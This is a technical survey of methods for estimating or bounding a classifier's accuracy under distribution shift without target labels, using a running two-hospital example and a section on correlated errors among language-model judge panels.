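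Having few unknowns is necessary but not sufficient. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) studies weights that follow an exponential formula with a limited number of parameters, and notes that different weights of this form can still produce exactly the same inputs. In the example of the two bell curves, multiplying a curve by an exponential function and rescaling it moves its mean, so a formula with one such factor per class lets each class move independently. If 80% of target inputs come from the curve around −1 and 20% from the curve around 1, the classes may have stayed where they were or swapped places. The classifier with its threshold at 0 is 84.1% accurate in the first case and 15.9% in the second.

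The paper also describes "weak identification", where substantially different weights produce inputs that are hard to distinguish with the available sample. If the blood test were positive for 52% of ill patients and 48% of healthy ones, it would still identify the shifted feature in principle. But the expected share of positive tests among B's flagged older patients would be 48.7% if age had shifted and 50.2% if the flag had. With 1,000 such patients, the typical sampling error is 1.6 points, which is larger than their difference.

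## What must hold for confidence or agreement between models to equal accuracy?

Some methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence on hospital B's scans, or from how often its predictions match those of other models, without stating an assumption about the shift. Since no method can work without an assumption, each must rely on some unstated condition on the missing labels.

### Average confidence

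Most classifiers give every label a probability, and the confidence of a prediction is the probability of the label chosen. Grouping target inputs by their confidence c gives

target accuracy = Σ_c p_t(c) · p_t(right|c)

If the classifier is calibrated on the target, a fraction c of its target predictions with confidence c are correct. The second factor is then c, so target accuracy equals average confidence, which requires no labels to compute.

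Suppose the hospital's classifier reports a confidence of 75% when it flags a scan and 87.5% when it doesn't. It is calibrated in A, because these are the shares it gets right there. Its average confidence in B is 82.25%. This matches the estimate under covariate shift because, for this classifier, being calibrated in B means that flagged and unflagged patients are each ill as often as in A. Under label shift, its average confidence is 8.25 points higher than its accuracy.

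Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for average confidence to equal accuracy, since overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. If 89.5% of B's flagged patients were ill and 77% of its unflagged patients were healthy, accuracy would again be 82.25%. The administrators would need labels from B to check whether the model is calibrated or its errors cancel. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on the source population are seldom calibrated on a new one.

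A common correction, called difference of confidence, starts from the classifier's accuracy in the source population A and adds the change in its average confidence from A to the target population B. If a classifier has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80% in A, and its average confidence in B is 85%, the estimate for B is 75%. This is right exactly when the classifier is overconfident by the same amount, here 10 points, in both populations. The classifier therefore doesn't have to be well calibrated, but equal overconfidence is still an assumption about B's labels.

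### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses confidence only to rank predictions. It chooses a threshold so that the share of source examples scoring below it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs scoring below the same threshold. The score can be the confidence itself or another measure of certainty, such as the negative entropy of the label probabilities. The score must take many values, so ATC does not work for a classifier with only two confidence levels.

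Some predictions below the threshold are right and some above it are wrong. The share below the threshold counts the first group as errors and misses the second, so

share below the threshold − error = share below and right − share above and wrong

ATC is therefore exact when these two kinds of mistake are equally common in the target. The choice of threshold makes them equally common in the source, but they may not be in the target. In the table, B has more low-confidence scans than A, although the classifier's accuracy on each side of the threshold is the same in both hospitals.

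| Per 1,000 patients | Below, wrong | Below, right | Above, wrong | Above, right | ATC estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 | 80% | 80% |
| Hospital B | 180 | 120 | 70 | 630 | 70% | 75% |

The estimate falls by ten points but accuracy falls by only five, because ATC counts every additional low-confidence scan as an error, even though the classifier classifies 40% of them correctly.

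Garg and colleagues analyse a small model in which ATC works. Each input has an invariant feature, whose sign always matches the label (+1 or −1), and a spurious feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the label only sometimes. Suppose the size of the invariant feature is spread evenly between 1 and 9. The classifier adds three times the spurious feature to the invariant one and predicts the sign of the total. Its confidence increases with the total's distance from zero.

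When the spurious feature matches the label, the total is at least 4 away from zero and the prediction is always right. When it doesn't match, the prediction is wrong if the invariant feature's size is below 3, which happens for a quarter of these inputs. If 20% of source inputs are mismatched, the source error is 5%. ATC then sets its threshold at a distance of 1 from zero. The inputs below it are the mismatched ones whose invariant feature has a size between 2 and 4, which is also a quarter of the mismatched inputs.

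If the spurious correlation changes so that 70% of target inputs are mismatched, the error and the share below the threshold both rise to 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5%. They remain equal for any share of mismatched inputs because both come entirely from that group, and the distribution within it does not change. The threshold must be estimated from the mismatched source examples, which may be few. With 10,000 source examples, the paper's bound limits the estimation error to at most about 5 percentage points with 95% probability.

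The estimate can fail if the invariant feature's range shrinks. Suppose the feature's size lies between 1 and 3.5 in the target and half the inputs are mismatched. The classifier is wrong on the 80% of mismatched inputs with sizes from 1 to 3, but the 60% with sizes from 2 to 3.5 are below the threshold. True accuracy is therefore 60%, but ATC estimates 70%. The smaller range removes some correct predictions below the threshold but none of the wrong ones above it. Garg and colleagues describe overestimation as the general result of a smaller range, but in this example it occurs only if the upper limit falls below 4. With a range from 1 to 5, both shares are 50% and ATC is still exact.

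Covariate shift and overlap hold throughout this model, since the invariant feature determines the label and every kind of target input occurs in the source. Exact importance weights would therefore give the right accuracy even when the range shrinks. ATC has the advantage of not having to estimate those weights, and its good benchmark results suggest that its two kinds of mistake often nearly balance in practice.

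### Disagreement between two models

If two models each have an error of 10%, they can disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs, so their disagreement does not have to equal their error. Yet Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that disagreement and error were close for image classifiers trained twice on the same data with different random seeds. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found the same for networks trained on separate datasets.

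To explain it, Jiang and colleagues consider all the models that repeated training could produce. With two classes, take the inputs for which a share q of these models predicts class 0. Two models drawn at random disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). Suppose that class 0 is also the true label for a share q of these inputs. A random model is wrong on them with probability 1 − q, and on the others with probability q. Its error is therefore

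q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which equals the disagreement. If this holds for every q, expected disagreement equals expected error over the whole population.

Disagreement between models equals their average error if the collection of models is calibrated on the target when its votes are treated as probabilities. With more than two classes, it is enough for calibration to hold on average over the classes. For example, suppose 80% of retrained models classify patients with a certain kind of scan as ill. Two models picked at random then disagree 32% of the time. If 80% of these patients are ill, the average error is also 32%, but if only half are ill, it is 50%, even though the votes are the same.

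Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that this result nearly restates its assumption. Expected disagreement is the average error the collection's members would have if its vote shares were the true label probabilities. A single model that outputs probabilities can provide the same number. They also call the approach circular, since verifying calibration on the target requires the labels that the method was meant to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

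The evidence on whether calibration holds under distribution shift is mixed. Jiang and colleagues used a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement was close to error except when the networks were trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photos. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on one image dataset and found that calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, and worsened further on a shifted dataset. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, so disagreement still tracked error. The calibration measures don't explain why.

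Another approach is to train the second model specifically as a check on the first. Call the original classifier f and the check model h. Their disagreement equals the error of f when

share where f is right and h disagrees = share where f is wrong and h agrees

This is the same kind of balance that ATC needs. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) try to make both shares small. They argue that the first is usually small because f and h learn from the same labelled data. The second may be large if the models make the same mistakes, which makes the estimated accuracy too high.

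They therefore use a group of check models, which need not predict the right answer as long as their wrong answers vary. When the group mostly disagrees with f on an input, the method gives that input a provisional label different from f's. It then retrains the group partly on these labels and repeats the process. Their guarantee requires the group to be right where f is right, and either right or diverse on the errors of f that the method has not yet found. Other methods train a second model to disagree with f as much as possible, which gives a bound on accuracy instead of an estimate.

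### Three classifiers and no labels

Agreement can sometimes determine accuracy without any labelled data, even from the source. The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the error rates of several observers classifying the same cases when nobody knew the true classes. They assumed the observers err independently given the true class.

Take three classifiers with two possible labels and accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Suppose their errors are independent given the label, and each classifier errs equally often in both classes. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

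a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

and rearranging gives

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Write u_i for 2p_i − 1, which is 0 for a classifier no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one. If the agreements are 74% for the first and second, 66% for the first and third, and 62% for the second and third, then

u₁u₂ = 0.48, u₁u₃ = 0.32, u₂u₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives u₁² = 0.64, so u₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. The positive solution has u₂ = 0.6 and u₃ = 0.4, which means accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, while the negative solution gives 10%, 20% and 30%. Both fit the data exactly, because swapping the names of the two labels doesn't change the agreements.

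*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) chooses between them by assuming that the classifiers are better than chance on average. The paper uses these equations to combine noisy labelling rules into training labels for a new model. The true label of one randomly chosen case would also help to choose between the solutions. If the first classifier is right about that case, the odds of the first solution against the second are multiplied by nine.

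Two classifiers would not be enough. An agreement of 74% gives only u₁u₂ = 0.48, so each accuracy could be anything from 74% to 100% even if both classifiers are better than chance. With three classifiers, the solution is unstable when they are weak. If the second and third are both 55% accurate, they agree 50.5% of the time, and with 1,000 inputs the sampling error in that figure is three times the figure's distance from 50%.

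Under label shift, the hospital's classifier misses 10% of ill patients and flags 30% of healthy ones, so its error rate differs between the two classes. Suppose the administrators also have the classifier that flags 70% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and a blood test that is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. They don't know any of these rates, but they know from a disease registry that a share q = 20% of B's patients are ill, and they are willing to assume that the three results are independent given illness.

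Let m_i be the share of patients that result i flags, and d_i its flag rate among the ill minus its flag rate among the healthy. Independence implies that

share flagged by both i and j − m_i m_j = q(1 − q) d_i d_j

In B, the hospital's classifier flags 42% of patients, the second classifier flags 22%, and the blood test is positive for 32%. 15% of patients are flagged by both classifiers, so the left-hand side is 0.15 − 0.42 × 0.22 = 0.0576, and it has the same value for the other two pairs. Dividing by q(1 − q) = 0.16 gives 0.36 for every product, so each d is 0.6 if the results are better than chance. The hospital's classifier therefore flags 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 90% of the ill and 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 30% of the healthy. Its accuracy is 74%, and the administrators have found this without using any of A's records. If they had wrongly assumed equal error rates in both classes, they would have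 got 73.1%.

*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves an error bound for a method of this kind when the class proportions are known. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many inputs. If the class proportions are also unknown, the administrators need to use the full pattern of results. Three yes-or-no results have eight possible combinations, whose shares give seven independent equations. The seven unknowns are the share of ill patients and two error rates for each result.

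### Three views of one input

Steinhardt and Liang extend this reasoning to any number of classes and to scores as well as yes-or-no predictions. They assume that each target input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the label. They also assume that the penalty for a wrong prediction is the sum of one term for each view, which depends only on that view and the label, and a term that does not depend on the label. A model that adds up the scores of three networks, each reading one view, meets the second assumption under the log loss, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability.

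The unknowns are the class proportions and, for each view, a matrix of the average score for each class given each true class. If the scores are predictions, these matrices are confusion matrices, which give each view's accuracy when combined with the class proportions. Under independence, the average product of scores from two or three views equals a sum over true classes of products of the unknowns. These averages can be measured on unlabelled inputs, and an algorithm called tensor decomposition then solves for the unknowns.

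Their Theorem 1 states that this recovers the proportions and matrices to within any error ε, up to the names of the classes. The number of inputs needed grows as 1/ε² and polynomially with the number of classes, but does not depend on the number of features. It is also larger if some class is rare, the penalty varies widely, or two classes produce similar average scores. If the views contain no information about the label, no number of inputs is enough. Source and target may differ in any way, since the theorem assumes independence only in the target.

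Steinhardt and Liang built each image from three random images of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and tested it on images that grew darker away from the centre. With 10,000 unlabelled test images, their estimates closely followed the true average penalty at every level of darkening. The construction guaranteed that the three parts were independent given the digit, so this result shows that the estimator works when its assumption holds. The thirds of an ordinary image would not be independent in this way, because they would share the same handwriting.

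Steinhardt and Liang offer a partial remedy. People write the digit 4 in several ways, and the views may be independent given the way it is written even if they aren't independent given the digit alone. The method still works if the analyst can supply scores that separate these subclasses. In B, the subclasses might be early and late disease, since early cases are harder to detect on both scans and blood tests. They leave open how much dependence the method could tolerate, and whether two independent views could at least give an upper limit on the penalty.

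### Errors that models share

Three copies of one model always agree. Every u² is then 1, so the calculation gives an accuracy of 100%, whatever the true figure. Partial copying also inflates the estimate. If two classifiers each have accuracy p and their errors have correlation ρ, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so

2a − 1 = 1 − 4p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The three-classifier method estimates 2p − 1 as the square root of this number. This estimate is too high whenever ρ is positive and the classifiers are better than chance.

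This problem now matters in practice because developers often use panels of language models as judges to decide which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often such judges make the same mistakes on 400 pairs of answers for which the correct choice is known. The last column below applies the formula above to their averages, treating all judges in a panel as equally accurate and equally correlated with one another.

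| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy implied by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 74% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 97% |

For the last panel, agreement would make an error rate of 8% look like about 3%. Frontier judges from different companies had about the same error correlation as those from one company. The error correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was much lower, at 0.07. Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause of the strong correlation among frontier judges.

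Some cases are harder than others, which is enough to break the independence assumption. Suppose three classifiers are always right on easy cases and 60% accurate on hard ones, with independent errors within each kind. If half the cases are hard, each classifier is 80% accurate, but any two agree 76% of the time, which would imply 86% accuracy if their errors were independent overall. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests whether judges err independently given both the label and the difficulty of the item. A panel could pass that test and still violate the assumption behind the three-classifier calculation.

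The Dawid–Skene method, which researchers now apply to language-model judges, has similar problems. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when answer quality is continuous, sorting answers into a few classes leaves an error that more items cannot remove. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with an explicit model of which judges tend to vote together. Such a model can correct for the kinds of shared error it describes, but it must still restrict what form those errors can take, because otherwise a unanimous panel could be entirely right or entirely wrong.

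### Checking with more classifiers

A fourth classifier makes it possible to test the independence assumption. Four classifiers have six pairwise agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so if the assumption holds, every group of three that includes a given classifier should give the same accuracy for it. Fu and colleagues note that these estimates differ in practice, and they take the mean or median. A difference too large to be due to chance is evidence that an assumption is wrong.

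Suppose a fourth classifier with an accuracy of 75% joins the three whose accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it shares errors with the third, the two might agree 75% of the time instead of the 60% expected under independence. The agreement rates among the first three classifiers still imply that the first is 90% accurate, but those among the first, third and fourth imply that it is 75% accurate. The administrators would know something was wrong, but they couldn't tell from these two estimates which was right.

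This check would miss errors that all the classifiers share equally. If four judges each had an accuracy of 92% and the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.56, every group of three would give an estimated accuracy of 97%. Likewise, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a measure of uncertainty based on split votes is zero for every unanimous panel, even when the panel is wrong.

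Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can all be, even if their errors are not independent. If two judges disagree on 30% of cases, for example, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this idea to build an alarm that goes off if no possible set of true answers would let all the judges meet a required standard.

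In the paper's example, GPT-4 graded 25 comparisons as 5 wins for model a, 10 wins for model b and 10 ties. A group of human graders gave the same comparisons 4 wins for a, 18 wins for b and 3 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two cannot both be right on more than half of the cases of every grade, but the counts do not support this. If the human grades were all correct, GPT-4 would still be right on more than half of each grade: 3 of the 4 wins for a, 10 of the 18 wins for b, and all 3 ties.

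The alarm would be justified for a standard of more than two thirds. If both judges met that standard, there could be at most 5 true wins for a, because the human graders reported only 4; at most 14 for b, because GPT-4 reported only 10; and at most 4 ties, because the human graders reported only 3. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons. Such an alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and, as *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) notes, it can never detect that judges who agree are wrong.

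A few target labels can provide information about accuracy that agreement alone cannot. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure both the judges' accuracy and their shared mistakes. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones from the same population. It models the joint distribution of all the classifiers' scores within each class, so it doesn't require the classifiers to make errors independently. The labels show which group of scores belongs to which class, and the unlabelled examples help determine each group's shape.

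Across tasks in healthcare, content moderation, chemistry and text classification, this reduced the error of the performance estimates by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. Shanmugam and colleagues also analyse when adding another classifier helps, in a simplified model where scores within each class follow independent normal distributions. Each new classifier adds something to estimate, so it must separate the classes well enough to compensate. A new classifier improves the part of their error bound that depends on unlabelled data only if the squared distance between its average scores for the two classes exceeds the average for the existing classifiers.

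## What range of accuracies can be stated when no single value is determined?

Hospital B's administrators may doubt that covariate shift holds exactly but still believe it nearly holds. They can then use partial identification, stating how far the assumption may fail and reporting the range of accuracies that remain possible.

Let the drift at an input x be p_t(f(x)|x) − p_s(f(x)|x), the difference between target and source in the chance that the prediction is right. If overlap holds,

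target accuracy = Σ_x p_t(x) · p_s(f(x)|x) + Σ_x p_t(x) · drift(x)

The first sum is the covariate shift estimate, which is 82.25% for hospital B. The second is the average drift. If the drift at every input lies between −δ and δ, the average does too, so accuracy in B lies within δ of 82.25%. Every value in that interval is possible, because flagged and unflagged scans could drift by the same amount. With δ = 0.05, the range is 77.25% to 87.25%.

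This holds for δ up to 0.125. Beyond that, the upper end rises more slowly, because the classifier's accuracy on unflagged patients is already 87.5% and can't exceed 100%. With δ = 0.2, the range is 62.25% to 97.9%. Any lack of overlap widens the range further. If a tenth of B's patients are children, whom A does not treat, and the other figures apply to the adults, δ = 0.05 gives a range of 69.5% to 88.5%.

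### The smallest damaging drift

Suppose the administrators will use the classifier only if its accuracy is at least 75%. The smallest δ that could bring it down to 75% is 0.8225 − 0.75 = 0.0725. At that drift, the classifier would correctly classify 67.75% of flagged patients and 80.25% of unflagged ones. If the drift affected only flagged patients, it would have to be larger, about 0.17, because they make up 42% of the total.

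The label shift reading implies much more drift than this. A flagged patient in B is then ill with probability 0.43 instead of 0.75, a drift of −0.32. Unflagged patients drift by 0.09 in the other direction, which partly offsets this, so accuracy falls by only 8.25 points. An interval with δ = 0.0825 therefore reaches down to 74%, but that bound on drift excludes the population that label shift implies. Including it requires a δ of about 0.32, which widens the range to 50% to 100%.

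The administrators could instead limit the average absolute drift. The limit must be at least 0.19 to allow for label shift, and a limit of 0.19 gives an accuracy range of 63.5% to 100%. This range is narrower, but still too wide to show whether accuracy is above 75%.

### Why 74% and 82.25% are not limits

Accuracy in B is 74% under label shift and 82.25% under covariate shift, but it can fall outside that range if both assumptions are false. In an earlier example, 40% of B's patients were ill, mostly at an early stage, and the accuracy was 66%. If B had a sharper scanner, 85% of its flagged patients might be ill and 90% of its unflagged patients healthy, for an accuracy of 87.9%. The flag rate is 42% in both cases.

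Unless the administrators can rule out one of the two assumptions, their range has to include both values, so it can't be narrower than the gap between them.

### Where the limit on drift comes from

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they apply a trial's results to other patients. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, describe the drift with a bias function. The function is the difference in average outcome between trial patients and target patients who have the same recorded characteristics and would receive the same treatment. It can't be estimated from the data, so they suggest judging its plausible size from how much outcomes vary between subgroups, studies or populations.

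Dahabreh and colleagues use the effect of a hepatitis C drug on platelet counts at one centre of a trial to estimate its effect at another. Across the trial's ten centres, the highest and lowest average counts differed by about 40 among treated patients and 56 among untreated patients, in the paper's units of a thousand platelets per millilitre. They therefore let the drug's effect differ between the two centres by up to 60 in either direction. A difference of 25 to 30 was enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. They call the results "only moderately sensitive" to the assumption, although the reversal comes at about half the largest difference they considered.

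Hospital B could use the same approach if other hospitals had already collected labels. Suppose that, for each kind of scan, the share of correct predictions at those hospitals differed from A's by at most 0.10. If the administrators assumed that B differs from A no more than those hospitals do, they could set δ = 0.10. The range for B would then be 72.25% to 92.25%, so they could not rule out an accuracy below 75%.

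Dahabreh and colleagues defend reporting a range instead of a single number as "inferential modesty", because a confidence interval reflects only sampling error. They also note that adding a fixed amount works best for outcomes without upper or lower limits. Probabilities have both, which is why the interval for B stopped being symmetric at δ = 0.125.

### Changing the odds instead

Multiplying the odds avoids this problem, because it always gives a valid probability. Steingrimsson and colleagues do this in their sensitivity analysis for transported prediction models. For an outcome y that is 0 or 1, they assume

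p_t(y|x) ∝ e^(ηy) · p_s(y|x)

so the odds of the outcome at every input are e^η times as high in the target as in the source. Covariate shift is the case η = 0. A positive η makes the outcome more likely at every input, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Once the analyst has fixed η, the target risk has a single value. Let g(x) be the source probability that y = 1, and let L₁ and L₀ be the penalties for the model's prediction when y is 1 and 0. The expected penalty at x is

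[L₁ · e^η · g(x) + L₀ · (1 − g(x))] / [e^η · g(x) + 1 − g(x)]

and averaging this over target inputs gives the risk. The analyst repeats the calculation for many values of η and plots the results with a confidence interval at each one. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, their main estimator still requires a correct model of g(x), even if the importance weights are right.

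With two classes, this is the factorizable joint shift described earlier, with e^η in place of b, so label shift in hospital B corresponds to η = −1.39.

The range for η comes from outside knowledge about how common the outcome is in the target. Suppose the administrators believe that between 15% and 45% of B's patients are ill. Then η runs from −1.82 to 0.43. Accuracy is 70.4% at the lower end and 82.1% at the upper end, but it peaks at 82.4% in between, so calculating it only at the two ends would miss the top of the range.

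The range of 70.4% to 82.4% is narrow mostly because it uses the same η for every input. If the administrators knew only that 15% to 45% of B's patients were ill, the accuracy could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. The population with 40% ill patients fits that belief, but its accuracy of 66% is outside the narrower range. Its odds of illness are only 3.5 times as high for flagged patients as for unflagged ones, compared with 21 times in A, and no single η can produce that change.

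Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the method with a study of heart disease. The source is patients who declined to join a randomised trial and had surgery, and the target is trial patients who had surgery. The model predicts death within ten years, and its performance is measured by the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The ten-year risk of death was 18.6% among patients outside the trial. The analysis allowed the risk in the target to be between half and double that figure (9.3% to 37.2%), which corresponds to η from −0.95 to 1.25.

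Over that range, the estimated Brier risk went from 0.11 to 0.27. Predicting a 50% chance of death for everyone gives 0.25, so the model may do worse than that.

### A second classifier that disagrees

The methods above need to be given the size of the violation. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) instead calculates a limit on the error from the inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with f on the source and disagree with it on the target. If a simple critic can do both, then there is a simple labelling rule under which f is nearly always right on the source but often wrong on the target. If no simple critic can, they consider a large error on the target less likely.

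For any critic h, let

Δ(f,h) = disagreement of f and h in the target − their disagreement in the source

If a single rule y* gives the true labels in both populations, disagreeing with y* is the same as making an error, so the target error of f is exactly its source error plus Δ(f,y*). The rule y* is unknown in the target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic they find, h′, has at least as large a discrepancy, Δ(f,y*) ≤ Δ(f,h′). With n_s source examples and n_t target inputs, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

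target error ≤ source error + Δ(f,h′) + √[(n_s + 4n_t) · log(1/γ) / (2 · n_s · n_t)]

where the first two terms on the right are sample estimates. The last term allows for sampling error. With 1,000 examples from each population and γ = 1%, it adds nearly 11 percentage points.

The best one-bit critic for the hospitals labels every patient ill. It disagrees with the classifier on the unflagged patients, who make up 58% of B and 40% of A, so its discrepancy is 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18. With unlimited data, the bound on B's error is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38, so the bound on its accuracy is at least 62%. The distance-based bound was 0.38 + λ, and the new assumption replaces the unknown λ.

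The argument for the assumption is that the critic is chosen to make f fail, whereas the true labels were not. The critics are linear functions of the network's internal features or of its logits, the raw scores it gives each label. Limiting critics to simple functions reflects a preference for simple explanations, the kind of preference Manski objects to. But the bound uses the most damaging simple function that can be found, which is more cautious than relying on the simplest one.

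Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with γ = 1%. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target features similar. A result counts as valid if the true error was no higher than the bound.

| Method | Average gap between stated and true error, points | Valid | Average excess in stated accuracy when invalid, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
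| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

The first two methods aim for an accurate estimate rather than a safe limit. An estimate equally likely to be too high or too low would be a valid limit about half the time, but both methods usually overestimated accuracy. The critic's bound was almost always valid but less precise. Some of that imprecision comes from small samples. One group of datasets included shifts with as few as 68 target inputs, for which the sampling term alone adds more than 18 points.

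A simpler remedy is to subtract a safety margin from an ordinary estimate. For each dataset, Rosenfeld and Garg learned a margin for ATC from all the other datasets and tested it on the one left out. With a target of 95% validity, the adjusted estimates were valid 94.4% of the time, with the same average gap of 15 points as the critic on logits. But the invalid estimates overstated accuracy by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic.

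### How the critic's bound can fail

The bound is least reliable for networks trained to make source and target features look alike. If source and target inputs are equally common, any critic with discrepancy Δ gives a rule that distinguishes them with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. Training that makes such rules fail therefore forces Δ to be small, whatever the true labels are. For these networks, the bound based on logits was valid for only 75% of shifts.

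Recalibrating hospital B's scanner has the same effect. Suppose label shift held at first, and the administrators then adjusted the scanner until it flagged 60% of scans, as A's does. Every one-bit critic would have zero discrepancy, so the bound would put the accuracy at 80% or more. But if the extra flagged patients were all healthy, the true accuracy would be 56%.

A change in the labels alone can also make the bound false. If the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, every critic has zero discrepancy and the bound equals the source error. In Steinhardt and Liang's example, where two digits swap names, the bound would be 5% when the true error is 95%.

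Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, write the bound without assuming one labelling rule for both populations, which brings back the joint error λ as an extra term. Since computing λ requires target labels, they return to assuming a single rule. Their contribution addresses inputs that are common in both populations, where the critic has to both agree and disagree with f, which can make the bound needlessly pessimistic. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. They report tighter bounds that remained reliable on several real datasets.

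The method also assumes that errors on these shared inputs contribute no more to the total error in the target than in the source. This assumption can fail even under covariate shift. Both kinds of scan occur in both hospitals, so if all of them count as shared, the upper bound on the error in B is A's error of 20%. If B flagged 80% of its scans, the accuracy there under covariate shift would be 77.5%, and the error of 22.5% would exceed the bound.

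The bound's validity also depends on the choice of critics. Rosenfeld and Garg found that giving the critic fewer features lowered the bound until it became invalid for many shifts. They used how quickly the critic learned to agree with f on the source as a rough warning, which let them trade safety for precision. A firm check of the assumption requires target labels. Using these labels for shifts with at least 500 target examples, they could be almost certain that the assumption held for 56% of the shifts with all features and 26% with logits. For the other shifts, the labels did not refute the assumption, but the margin was too small to confirm it.

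### Ranges for prediction sets and for both kinds of shift

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) deals with the coverage of prediction sets rather than accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. The paper bounds how much coverage changes between source and target, averaged over all the coverage levels an analyst might aim for. For an unlabelled target input, the true label's score is unknown, but the scores of all possible labels are known, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Using these two extremes gives a bound that is valid for any shift, apart from sampling error.

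It is also loose. With two labels, the lowest score normally belongs to the label the classifier predicts and the highest to the other label. The extremes are therefore a population where the classifier is always right and one where it is always wrong, so the same approach would put its accuracy between 0% and 100%.

Their narrower version replaces the extremes with labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities and labels drawn at random. For hospital B, the first gives an accuracy of 82.25%, which is the classifier's average confidence, and the second gives 50%. The true accuracy is outside this range if the classifier is underconfident on average or worse than a coin toss. Correia and Louizos state that the narrower range is not guaranteed to contain the true score, although it did in most of their tests.

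They use both versions to weight the labelled source examples that set the threshold for the prediction sets. The table shows results for slightly and severely corrupted photographs with 1,000 possible labels, where the sets should contain the right label 90% of the time.

| Method | Coverage, slight | Labels per set, slight | Coverage, severe | Labels per set, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79% | 3 | 30% | 3 |
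| Weights from the extremes | 93% | 18 | 75% | 151 |
| Weights from the narrower version | 95% | 29 | 84% | 266 |
| Threshold set with target labels | 90% | 11 | 90% | 339 |

Both corrections improved coverage a great deal, but neither reached 90% under severe corruption. One of them started from a bound that is always valid, but making that bound smaller does not guarantee a particular coverage. Under slight corruption, the sets were larger than necessary. Correia and Louizos warn that reweighting can reduce coverage when there is little or no shift. They suggest checking for a shift first, but unlabelled inputs can't always reveal one.

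Chen and Xia bound the error when both the inputs and their relation to the labels change:

target error ≤ source error + C₁ · (distance between inputs) + C₂ · (difference between labels)

Both terms use the matched pairs of nearby inputs described earlier. C₁ depends on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes, and on how sensitive the penalty is to the output. C₂ measures how sensitive the penalty is to the label. One test used a model trained on one family of enzymes to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, and applied it to 179 other families. The true errors were mostly just below the bound.

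But the label term used measured temperatures from those families, so the bound helps explain an error that an analyst can already measure. It shows how much of the limit comes from the inputs and how much from the labels. To use the bound before labels arrive, the analyst would have to choose a value for the label term, and that value would play the same role as δ.

### What a range costs

The administrators want to know whether accuracy in B is at least 75%. The table gives the range under each assumption, ignoring sampling error.

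| Assumption about B | Possible accuracy | Settles the question? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | No |
| Drift of at most 0.32, enough to include label shift | 50% to 100% | No |
| Labels between random and the classifier's own probabilities | 50% to 82.25% | No |
| No larger rise in error than the best one-bit critic implies | 62% to 100% | No |
| Same change in odds for every scan, 15% to 45% of patients ill | 70.4% to 82.4% | No |
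| Drift of at most 0.10 | 72.25% to 92.25% | No |
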